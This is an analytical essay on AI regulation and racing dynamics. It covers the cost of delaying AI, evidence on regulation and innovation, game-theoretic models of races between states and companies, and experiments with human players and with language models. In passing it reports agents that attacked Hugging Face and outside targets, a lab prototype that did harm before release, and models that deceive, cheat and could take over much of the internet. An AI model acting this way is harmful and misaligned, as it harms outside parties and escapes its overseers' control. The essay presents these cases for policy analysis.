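Gans seems right about ordinary harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which are mostly what he has in mind, but nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone. People did learn a great deal from the incident at Hugging Face that they would not have learned with the agents switched off. That favours letting developers run new models under close watch and with limited access, then extending access as evidence comes in.

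### What a year's delay must achieve

Suppose delaying AI by a year causes L extra deaths in a population of N. As a rough estimate, the delay saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than L/N. With 6 million extra deaths among 8 billion people, the break-even reduction is 0.075 percentage points. For a rule that delays AI by only 30 days, it is about 0.006 points.

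About 62 million people die each year, so the example assumes that AI would have saved roughly one in ten of them. If AI would have saved them all, the reduction in danger needed to justify the delay rises to nearly 0.8 percentage points. Someone who puts the danger at 10% and thinks a year of work would remove a hundredth of it expects a reduction of 0.1 points, which justifies the delay under the first assumption but not the second. Someone who puts the danger at 0.05% should oppose the delay under either assumption.

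The calculation leaves out lost income and illness short of death, which would raise the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay. It also leaves out future generations and disasters short of extinction, which would lower that threshold. Counting years of life instead of lives would lower it too, since most people who die in an ordinary year are old, unless AI would have given the old centuries more to live. The calculation also assumes that delay reduces the risk, which might be false if a less careful rival took the lead in the meantime.

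In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a fuller version of this calculation. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 with ageing cured, then building superintelligence at once raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, that chance must be below 33%.

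Those limits apply to a choice between now and never. When waiting is possible and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of zero for a starting risk of 5%, eight months for 20%, and more than nine years for 50%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay rises to 2.6 years if people value a year of life 3% less for each year that it lies in the future, but returns to zero if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good.

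The eight-month figure depends on a questionable simplification. Bostrom assumes everyone has the same chance of dying each year, so a 40-year life expectancy implies that 2.5% of people die annually. By his own count of 170,000 deaths a day, the actual rate is about 0.8%. Using 0.8% in the same equation lengthens the wait from eight months to nearly 11 years, or perhaps a year or two less because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. So even someone who cares only about people now living, and who expects AI to cure ageing, may have good reason to wait.

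Olle Häggström attacks the paper on other grounds in *Full speed ahead!*, complaining that Bostrom counts only people alive today and says nothing about their consent. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom does state that he has set future generations aside and that a full judgement would have to include them.

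### What regulation has done to innovation

Economists have some evidence on how regulation affects innovation, though little of it comes from rules like those proposed for AI. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French labour laws, many of which apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. Companies just under that size were less likely to patent than the general trend would predict. They also responded with less innovation than other companies when demand in their export markets rose, presumably because growth would have taken them over the threshold. The three economists fitted a model to these data and estimated that the laws reduce French innovation by a little over 5%. The loss was almost entirely in minor improvements.

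A frontier developer is so far above any such threshold that it has no reason to stay small. The French result is more relevant to a company approaching $500 million in revenue, where the heavier duties of California's SB 53 begin.

Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of American medicines found a much larger effect. He used data from before the 1962 law, which made companies prove that drugs worked, to predict that about 40 new drugs a year would have appeared without it. The actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16. After allowing for the useless drugs the law kept off the market, he estimated that its cost to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs.

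Later researchers found that the law could not explain the whole fall in new drugs. The fall had begun before 1962, and it happened in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell roughly sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Regulation could still have had a large effect, but a smaller one than Peltzman estimated. Critics also disputed how he measured the number of missing drugs that would have been any good.

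Leaving safety to the courts can also slow innovation. Gans cites a finding by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% when it seemed that product liability might be extended.

These results suggest that how much regulation reduces innovation depends heavily on the kind of rule. Approval rules that require years of trials can plausibly prevent a large share of new products, while a duty to publish a safety plan is much closer to paperwork. The patent studies also measure only the inventions lost to regulation. They don't count the disasters avoided, and avoiding disasters would be the main purpose of AI rules.

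### Whether the rules would serve the companies

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Economists call the result regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing it, and Amodei complained in his September 2026 essay that the company's support for regulation had drawn the charge.

Parts of that essay do invite suspicion. He proposes that AI companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and says coordination would let them do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If several steelmakers proposed limiting output in the same way, a competition lawyer would call it a cartel. He notes that some of what he proposes would be legally difficult without government support.

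But a company's motive doesn't tell us whether a rule is good. Capture is a greater danger with licences than with waiting periods or embedded evaluators, which mostly burden the leading companies. Companies can also capture regulation by making it weak, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill is more open to that criticism than to Stigler's.

Some people who take the danger seriously still distrust government to deal with it. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) argues that companies take future harm into account better than politicians do. A retiring farmer won't ruin his soil, because that would reduce the price of the farm, but a politician about to leave office has no similar financial stake in the future. This is a fair point about losses that fall on the owner, but it doesn't apply to harm done to other people, and Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important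 ways.

In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Richard Ngo worried that rules strict enough to satisfy people who think disaster is nearly certain could themselves cause a disaster. They might lead to totalitarian government, or put AI in the hands of officials worse than the companies at making it safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, agreed that regulation often goes wrong but compared it to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. He was particularly afraid of a selective pause that exempted the big companies. He thought a simple pause for everyone would be harder to corrupt than a complicated system of tests.

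Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Companies might fill in forms instead of reducing risks. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where the public would see less of it. A temporary pause could become permanent without a clear decision to make it so. Officials also have a personal reason to err on the side of delay, since newspapers can name the victims of a product officials approved but not the people who died because officials held one back.

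### What the time would be for

A delay is worth little unless people use it. Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 for this reason. He thinks safety research then would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study how these behaviors arise and test ways of preventing them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He also sees a reason to hurry, because he fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

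Bostrom and Kokotajlo also think late delays are worth more than early ones. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after a powerful system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He would often hurry to that point and pause there for a few months or years. Kokotajlo guessed in 2024 that a one-year pause around the arrival of human-level AI would have roughly half the benefit of a ten-year one, and would raise the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. The researcher Matthew Barnett, who put the total risk at not much more than 10%, doubted that any policy could remove so much of it.

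Leaving the pause until late has two problems. A powerful model can be harmful even while it is still in the laboratory, as OpenAI's prototype demonstrated. Each new model is also more useful to study than the last, so a company can always say that it would be better to stop after the next one. Slowing down over several generations, as Amodei wants, would avoid some of this, because researchers would get time with each model before the next one arrives.

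His verdict on 2023 also seems too harsh, because laboratory research is only one use for the time. Governments could have spent those months hiring specialists, writing rules for reporting accidents and working out how to inspect a data centre, none of which required a model capable of deception. Most governments still have much of this work to do.

### Preparing before the evidence is in

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a way around Collingridge's dilemma. They argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now but spend almost without limit on building the capacity to regulate well later. They favour duties to report risks to government, protection for employees who reveal dangers, government testing of models, better security against theft and much better pay for technical staff. They consider the burden on companies very small. A reporting rule that the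 Biden administration proposed but never completed would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months.

They also want rules that officials can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have needed to pass a new law to change the $100 million threshold, whereas an agency could have changed it by regulation.

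Winter and Bullock concede that giving officials new powers may tempt them to misuse those powers. They left broader emergency powers off their list for this reason, after the US government threatened Anthropic with wartime authorities in a contract dispute. This makes their proposals easier to accept, but an agency with excellent information and no power to stop a training run could only ask the company to stop or ask Congress to act, and Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

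Their essay appeared in April 2026, before the summer's incidents, and its advice to wait for clearer signs of danger now seems somewhat less persuasive. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote after those incidents in a guest post for the economist Noah Smith's blog. They are unsure how soon AI will fully automate its own development, but they want the United States to start building the means to slow it, choosing steps that would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated.

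One device that Winter and Bullock recommend, a law that takes effect only when a specified event occurs, could fill much of the gap. The trigger might be an independent test showing that a model can carry out most AI research without people. Until then, a government that wanted to stop a developer would have to show that the developer's model was dangerous. Afterwards, the developer would have to show that the model was safe enough to continue. Legislators would still have to choose the trigger before they fully understood the danger, but they could debate it before any particular company had billions of dollars depending on the choice.

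## When competition makes holding back irrational

A delay that would be worthwhile if everyone observed it can leave a country worse off if it delays alone. People who object to regulation by pointing to rivals often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is the right model, racing is the rational choice even for a government that is frightened of AI. Whether it is the right model depends largely on how bad a disaster would be compared with losing the race.

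### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms and invite each to betray the other. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by talking, whatever the other does. So both talk, and both spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet. Agreeing beforehand to keep quiet would not help, because each would gain by breaking the agreement.

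A trust dilemma, which game theorists usually call a stag hunt, works differently. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer half a stag to a hare, so neither has a reason to leave while the other stays. But a hunter who expects his partner to go after a hare should go after one too. Hunting together and hunting apart are both stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, because neither hunter gains by changing course alone.

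In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States should race even if it knew that China would pause, whereas in a trust dilemma it should race only if it expects China to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' own assumptions, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If so, they argue, a race makes war between great powers, loss of control over AI, and damage to liberal democracy more likely. Both states should therefore prefer restraint, provided each can trust the other.

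### A worked example

Suppose two equal states both want to build superintelligence first. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. A disaster harms each state by C, so if C is 2, a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good. Each state either races or pauses until the work is safe.

If only one state races, it is sure to win, but there is a 15% chance that its AI causes a disaster for both. If both race, each adds its own 15% risk, so the chance of a disaster is 1 − (0.85 × 0.85), or 27.75%. If no disaster happens, each is equally likely to win. If both pause, they reach the technology later and safely, and each is again equally likely to win. The table gives one state's expected payoff.

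| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| State races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.36125 − 0.2775C |

When the rival pauses, pausing is at least as good as racing if

0.5 ≥ 0.85 − 0.15C, which means C ≥ 0.35 / 0.15 ≈ 2.33.

When the rival races, pausing is at least as good if

−0.15C ≥ 0.36125 − 0.2775C, which means C ≥ 0.36125 / 0.1275 ≈ 2.83.

When C is below 2.33, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If C is 2, for instance, a state whose rival pauses gets 0.55 by racing and 0.5 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets −0.19 by racing and −0.30 by pausing. So both race and get −0.19 each, although they would have got 0.5 each if both had paused.

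Between 2.33 and 2.83, the two states are in a trust dilemma, where each does best by copying the other. Above 2.83, a state should pause even if its rival races. It would still like to win, but joining the race would nearly double the risk of disaster for a less than even chance of winning.

Bessent has said that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead on AI. On that view, losing is about as bad as anything that could happen, so C is close to zero and racing is the right choice. Someone who thinks human extinction would be many times worse than Chinese leadership in AI would reach a different answer using the same table.

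### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

Pausing while a rival races makes sense only if a second racer adds risk of its own. Suppose instead that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the risk stays at 15% however many states race. A state whose rival is racing then gets 0.425 − 0.15C by racing and −0.15C by pausing. The 0.15C term is the same in both, so racing is better by 0.425 even if the disaster would kill everyone.

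Several published models have this feature. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build AI that can replace people at most or all economic and military tasks. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. A country that proceeds carefully against a hurrying rival gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country hurries, both lose c.

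Hurrying while the other country is careful raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, mutual care becomes stable too, and they are in a trust dilemma. With A − B equal to 1 and x equal to 0.1, the threshold is c = 0.4. However large c is, hurrying remains the best reply to a rival that hurries, because the country then bears c either way.

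*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, reaches a similar result in terms of probability. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma once the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% for someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad.

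Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the cancellation. His players are already racing, and each decides when to deploy. The winner takes nearly everything and a disaster ruins both, so waiting protects nobody. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect when they deploy, although it greatly affects whether deploying is worthwhile. The worse the possible disaster, the more situations in which both sides rationally deploy something they expect to do harm. Tan calls these situations the "suicide region". He also predicts that smaller accidents will not stop the race, because the prize for winning will be as large as before.

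Tan's result is compatible with RAND's, although he presents it as a challenge. Both imply that a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. The countries in RAND's analysis still have a chance to settle on mutual caution before they begin, which those in Tan's have lost.

Whether holding back is irrational depends largely on whether a second racer adds danger. If the first superintelligence could take over the world within days, a slower rival's project might hardly matter, and Tan's assumption would be about right. But if many systems can cause disasters, by escaping or by falling into the wrong hands, each additional developer adds to the risk. The 2026 incidents look more like the second case, since agents from more than one source attacked outsiders. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that including existential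 and systemic risks that accumulate in the analysis could create conditions for cooperation. In the comments on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author accepts that if a loser's AI could also cause a disaster, pausing might be best whatever the rival did.

### Cutting corners to stay ahead

A second racer can also make the first one more reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

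A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety a little is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When n teams know nothing about anybody's capability, including their own, the gain and the loss balance at

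s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More rivals and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher µ means more safety, because skill then matters more than risk-taking.

The surprising result is how the chance of disaster changes with what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances when µ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
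|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If the leading team knows exactly how far ahead it is, the highest safety level it can keep is its lead divided by e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

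As an exception, full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge when teams dislike each other less (a lower e) and skill counts for little (a low µ). With two teams and both e and µ at 0.5, the danger is 78% if each team knows only its own capability, but 67% if every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Complete ignorance is still safest, at 50%.

These numbers are so alarming partly because the model limits how bad a disaster can be. On the worked example's scale, where losing counts as 0 and winning as 1, an enmity of e corresponds to a C of (1 − e)/e. Maximum enmity gives a C of 0, and C reaches 2.33 only when enmity falls to 0.3.

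The result is a weaker argument for secrecy than it looks. Each team in the model chooses its safety level once, so no team can respond to a rival slowing down by slowing down too. The model includes knowledge of a rival's strength, which can lead a team to gamble, but leaves out knowledge of the rival's actions, which would let a team hold back on the condition that the rival does too.

### Leaders and followers

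In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race between states in which a disaster can be much worse than losing and one state can be ahead. Most of the researchers are philosophers, and two work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Each state in the model chooses between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of disaster if that state wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Racing adds 0.15 units of capability, and the more capable state is more likely to win, but luck also matters, so a state that pauses can still beat one that races.

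Four outcomes are possible. In Preemption, both states race and nothing else is stable. In Trust, racing together and pausing together are both stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The formulas in the appendix give these ranges of C when the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
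|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

A wide gap discourages the leader from taking risks, since it will probably win anyway, but encourages the follower, which will probably lose and so has little to protect. Racing is hardest to prevent when the gap is about 0.13, slightly less than the 0.15 that a racer gains. The follower can then narrowly overtake a leader that pauses, so both states race unless C is above about 3.1.

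A large lead makes restraint much easier for the state that has it. If two states have equal capabilities and one is racing, the other should pause only if C is above 8.86. With an advantage of 0.2, it should pause once C is above 1.35. This supports people who want the United States to build up a lead so that it can slow down later, if it can get a lead that large and is willing to give it up by slowing down. A smaller lead of about 0.1 makes mutual restraint harder to reach than between equals.

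Making victory less valuable also helps. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, two equal states can sustain a pause at a C of 0.81 instead of 1.59. Greater uncertainty about who will win has a similar effect.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see C as high, which would make a moratorium more plausible. Their evidence on governments is weak and includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Opinion polls do show public alarm, but the American government's statements in 2026 suggest that its leaders are much less worried.

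### Racing and pacing over time

Real developers make decisions every month and can respond to one another. When players interact repeatedly with no known last round, the threat of future punishment can keep them cooperating even in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues show that this threat is less effective when one side can win outright and end the game. Restraint is easier to sustain if the final breakthrough is probably far off, careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, and arriving first is not overwhelmingly valuable.

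The most useful model of this kind for the present dispute is in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which analyzes when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Each company chooses its speed of development, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change it at any time.

The more capable company's model sets the frontier. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below this threshold. Once the frontier passes it, both companies face a hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time. The hazard may stay constant or rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company's profits grow at rate α as its own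 capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a company always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two companies that are level race until they reach the safety threshold, which is harmless, and then advance at speed g to stay on it. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are too far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting. A company that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it.

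Which strategy is stable depends on a quantity called the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable to the companies as it actually is.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

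The factor 1 − g is the extra speed a company gains by racing instead of pacing. When both companies race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so a hazard smaller than that doesn't deter them from racing. When one company slows down and its rival doesn't, the slower company loses growth of (1 − g)α. If the hazard is greater than that, the company gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races. If the hazard is between these two thresholds, each company wants to match the other, so they face a trust dilemma.

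In an invented example, a year of racing makes a company's own profits grow at a rate of 20% and its rival's shrink at 10%, safety advances at half of full speed, and the hazard above the threshold is constant. If the yearly chance of disaster is below 5%, the companies race. Between 5% and 10% they may race or pace, and above 10% a permanent race is no longer stable. If safety advanced at nine-tenths of full speed, these boundaries would fall to 1% and 2%. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain as well as less costly.

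A company in this example would race at a 4% yearly risk of disaster even if it trusted its rival completely, because it counts only its own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the harm to society would hold back more readily.

### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

The companies above can see each other's progress immediately. In an extension of the model, a new capability stays secret for a fixed time L before the company deploys it, so a company can pretend to pace while racing in private. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheating company has a lead of L × (1 − g) and earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

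If the hazard is high enough that racing would be unstable anyway, pacing holds no matter how long disclosure is delayed. If the hazard is too low for pacing, it fails even with prompt disclosure. Between these levels, pacing holds only up to some maximum delay, provided the hazard never gets high enough to make a company slow down alone.

If the companies in the invented case also discount future profits at 15% a year, the formula gives a maximum delay of about ten weeks when the yearly hazard is 5.1%, two years at 6%, and eight years at 8%. Secrecy therefore matters most when the hazard is barely high enough for the companies to pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the actual delay.

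This extension probably understates the problem, because it assumes that a hidden model creates no profit or danger until its release. OpenAI's prototype attacked Hugging Face without ever being released, and a company can use a hidden model to build the next one.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), also gives a reason to be careful about transparency. In its model, each company can stop only once, and permanently, and disaster strikes at some unknown level of capability. At some point each company would rather stop, provided its rival does too. If each finds out immediately when the other stops, both stop by that point, because the first to stop knows the other will follow. If they find out slowly, both may race until disaster is certain.

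They then add the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. When a company strongly suspects this, it races to the end. With moderate trust, either stopping at once or racing forever can be stable. With high trust, two rational companies rarely race forever. However, quicker detection can do harm at moderate trust, because a company then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, and each may wait for the other. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, although a larger one would remove this problem.

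Both papers are probably right about the direction of the effects of trust and visibility, but a regulator can't use either paper to determine how much of each is enough, because nobody knows how large the hazard is and there is no agreed way to measure the gap between AI capabilities and safety.

### People in a laboratory race

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play rival companies in two-player races, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and every later round,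 so the average length was nine rounds.

The player who got furthest won 100 points, and players who tied split them. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers did not face this risk and kept what they had earned.

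The two researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance, were wrong. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, also didn't predict how they would play.

The more interesting findings came from unplanned analyses. A player was more likely to choose Unsafe after the rival had done so, and the odds nearly doubled for a player who was level with the rival and had just played Safe. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, which is the finding in the paper's title, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading either pattern as cause and effect.

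The rules also made it very attractive to play Unsafe occasionally. Against a rival who always played Safe, one Unsafe round out of nine was enough to win the whole prize, and even in the 90% group it carried only a 10% risk of a setback. This may help explain why raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made so little difference. Frontier AI developers may not be able to gain as much by taking so little risk.

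The larger problem is that the setback hit only the winner, so the experiment did not test the shared disaster at the centre of the theoretical dispute, in which one competitor's carelessness ruins its rivals too. The experiment does make it plausible that people copy a rival's risk-taking, which is how cooperation fails in a trust dilemma.

### The same race played by language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same two-player race and compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time, respectively.

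Much of the difference between the human players and the models did not show in the averages. The researchers used a program to group records with similar sequences of moves, and it found eleven groups. Human players appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe 54% of the time, almost exactly the human average, but more than half of its records fitted none of the groups.

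It is also unclear how well models understand the game. The researchers put 685 test questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. In another test, replacing "Safe" and "Unsafe" with meaningless letters changed how a model played, although the rules stayed the same.

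Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. Adding players did not consistently make the models more or less reckless. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it led. This pattern reversed when the instructions described its company's executive as fond of risk.

We can learn little about governments or companies from these findings. But anyone who wants to simulate an AI race with a language model has reason to be cautious, because the result could depend on the choice of model and the wording of the instructions.

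### What the models take for granted

In most of the models a pause is safe, and in many it eventually leads to the prize. In the worked example, each pausing state gets half of the prize without risk. If a joint pause still carried a 5% chance of disaster, C would have to reach 3.75 instead of 2.33 for the pause to be stable.

If a pause meant that neither state ever got the technology, a state whose rival paused would gain by racing whenever C was below 5.67. If C were between 2.83 and 5.67, each state would race if the other paused and pause if the other raced, which game theorists call a game of chicken. A permanent ban is therefore harder to sustain between rivals than a pause with a credible way of ending it.

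Few of the models have more than two players. If five equal states shared the prize in the worked example, each would get only a fifth of it by pausing, and a pause by all five would be stable only if C were above 4.33. But a fifth state would gain little by joining four that were already racing, and it should stay out if C were above 1.13. More players therefore make a general pause harder to sustain, but they don't always lead everyone to race.

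Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed amount of resources among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, companies race even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Merging companies can help in some of the cases they study, but it would add to Howard's worry about a few companies holding too much power. Models of racing cannot show which danger is greater.

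In most of these games, every player also knows the risks. If a single racer's risk is p instead of 15%, the trust dilemma in the worked example covers values of C from (0.5 − p)/p to (1 − p)/(2p). That range is 9 to 9.5 at a risk of 5%, and 49 to 49.5 at 1%. So a government that puts the risk at 1% should race unless it thinks a disaster would be about 50 times as bad as winning would be good.

Two governments that value every outcome the same way can still choose differently if they disagree about the risk. If C is 5 for both, a government that puts the risk at 15% should pause even while its rival races, and one that puts it at 1% should race whatever its rival does, so the first would give way to the second.

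The 15% figure has a weak basis. Roussel and colleagues chose it after looking at surveys of AI researchers' opinions about catastrophic outcomes. Those surveys did not measure how much danger a race adds compared with a pause, which is what the model requires. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both companies can see exactly where the safety threshold is. Real companies would first have to agree on where it is, and each would have a reason to place it high.

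A large possible disaster deters a country from racing if only the developer would suffer, because the country can protect itself by staying out. A disaster that would strike everyone can deter less, because a country that stays out may suffer it anyway. Tan therefore suggests using liability to make the developer bear the damage, or sharing the prize to reduce the reward for winning. Either could work between companies under one legal system, but two rival superpowers have no court that could make the winner pay.

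Finally, most of the models of rival countries treat each country as one person with a single set of interests. A president may care more about the next election than about a disaster in ten years. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* noted that superintelligence might save an ageing leader's own life, which could make him more willing to gamble than his country should be. Other leaders might be more cautious than their voters.

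A company's C differs from that of the country it works in. A company that stood to gain $100 billion by winning and could lose no more than $100 billion in a disaster would have a C of 1, well within the range that produces a prisoner's dilemma, even if the disaster would cost its country a hundred times as much. American companies could therefore be trapped in a race with each other while the American and Chinese governments faced only a trust dilemma. The American government could end the domestic race by binding all its companies at once, since none would then fall behind the others by obeying. Competition at home is therefore a reason for regulation, but competition from abroad remains an objection to it because the American government cannot bind Chinese companies.

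## Companies that hold back while competitors continue

A company that fears what it is building could stop building it. The usual answer is that the work would go on anyway, in worse hands. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument, and for a frontier developer it runs like this:

1. If we do not build this system, somebody else will build it about as soon.
2. They would be less careful than we are.
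3. Our building it does not make them go faster or take more risks.
4. A company may do something dangerous if refusing would leave the world no safer.

Therefore we may build it.

The first three premises are claims about rivals, and the fourth is a claim about ethics.

### Whether it matters that someone else would do it

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined an unemployed chemist named George, who has a family to support and objects to chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that works on them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would do the research with much more zeal. Anyone who judges acts only by their results should tell George to accept. Williams thought that this advice ignored George's integrity, and that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. Ordinary moral judgments partly support him, since we don't blame a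 burglar any less because a second burglar was waiting to rob the same house.

Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to judging actions by their results in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He separated two excuses that people often confuse. One is that my contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered it with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. If every bandit takes one villager's bowl, each clearly does harm. If they each take one bean from every bowl instead, no villager can notice what any one bandit did, but everybody still goes hungry. Small shares of a large harm must therefore count. If five companies each add a 2% risk of disaster, each can call its share small, but together they add nearly 10%.

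The other excuse is that somebody else will do it if I don't. Glover took it more seriously, and thought that people who care about results must sometimes accept it. But he wanted them to consider the side effects first, including the effect of their example on others.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), considered two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made the man any worse off, given what the other did. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Frank Jackson replied in 1987 that the group may have acted wrongly even though no member did, given what the others were going to do.

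The disagreement between Parfit and Jackson matters less for AI than it might seem. Parfit's view implies that developers who could jointly avoid a disaster should look for a way to hold back together. A developer may carry on alone under Jackson's view, but only if the first three premises are true.

### When restraint changes the outcome

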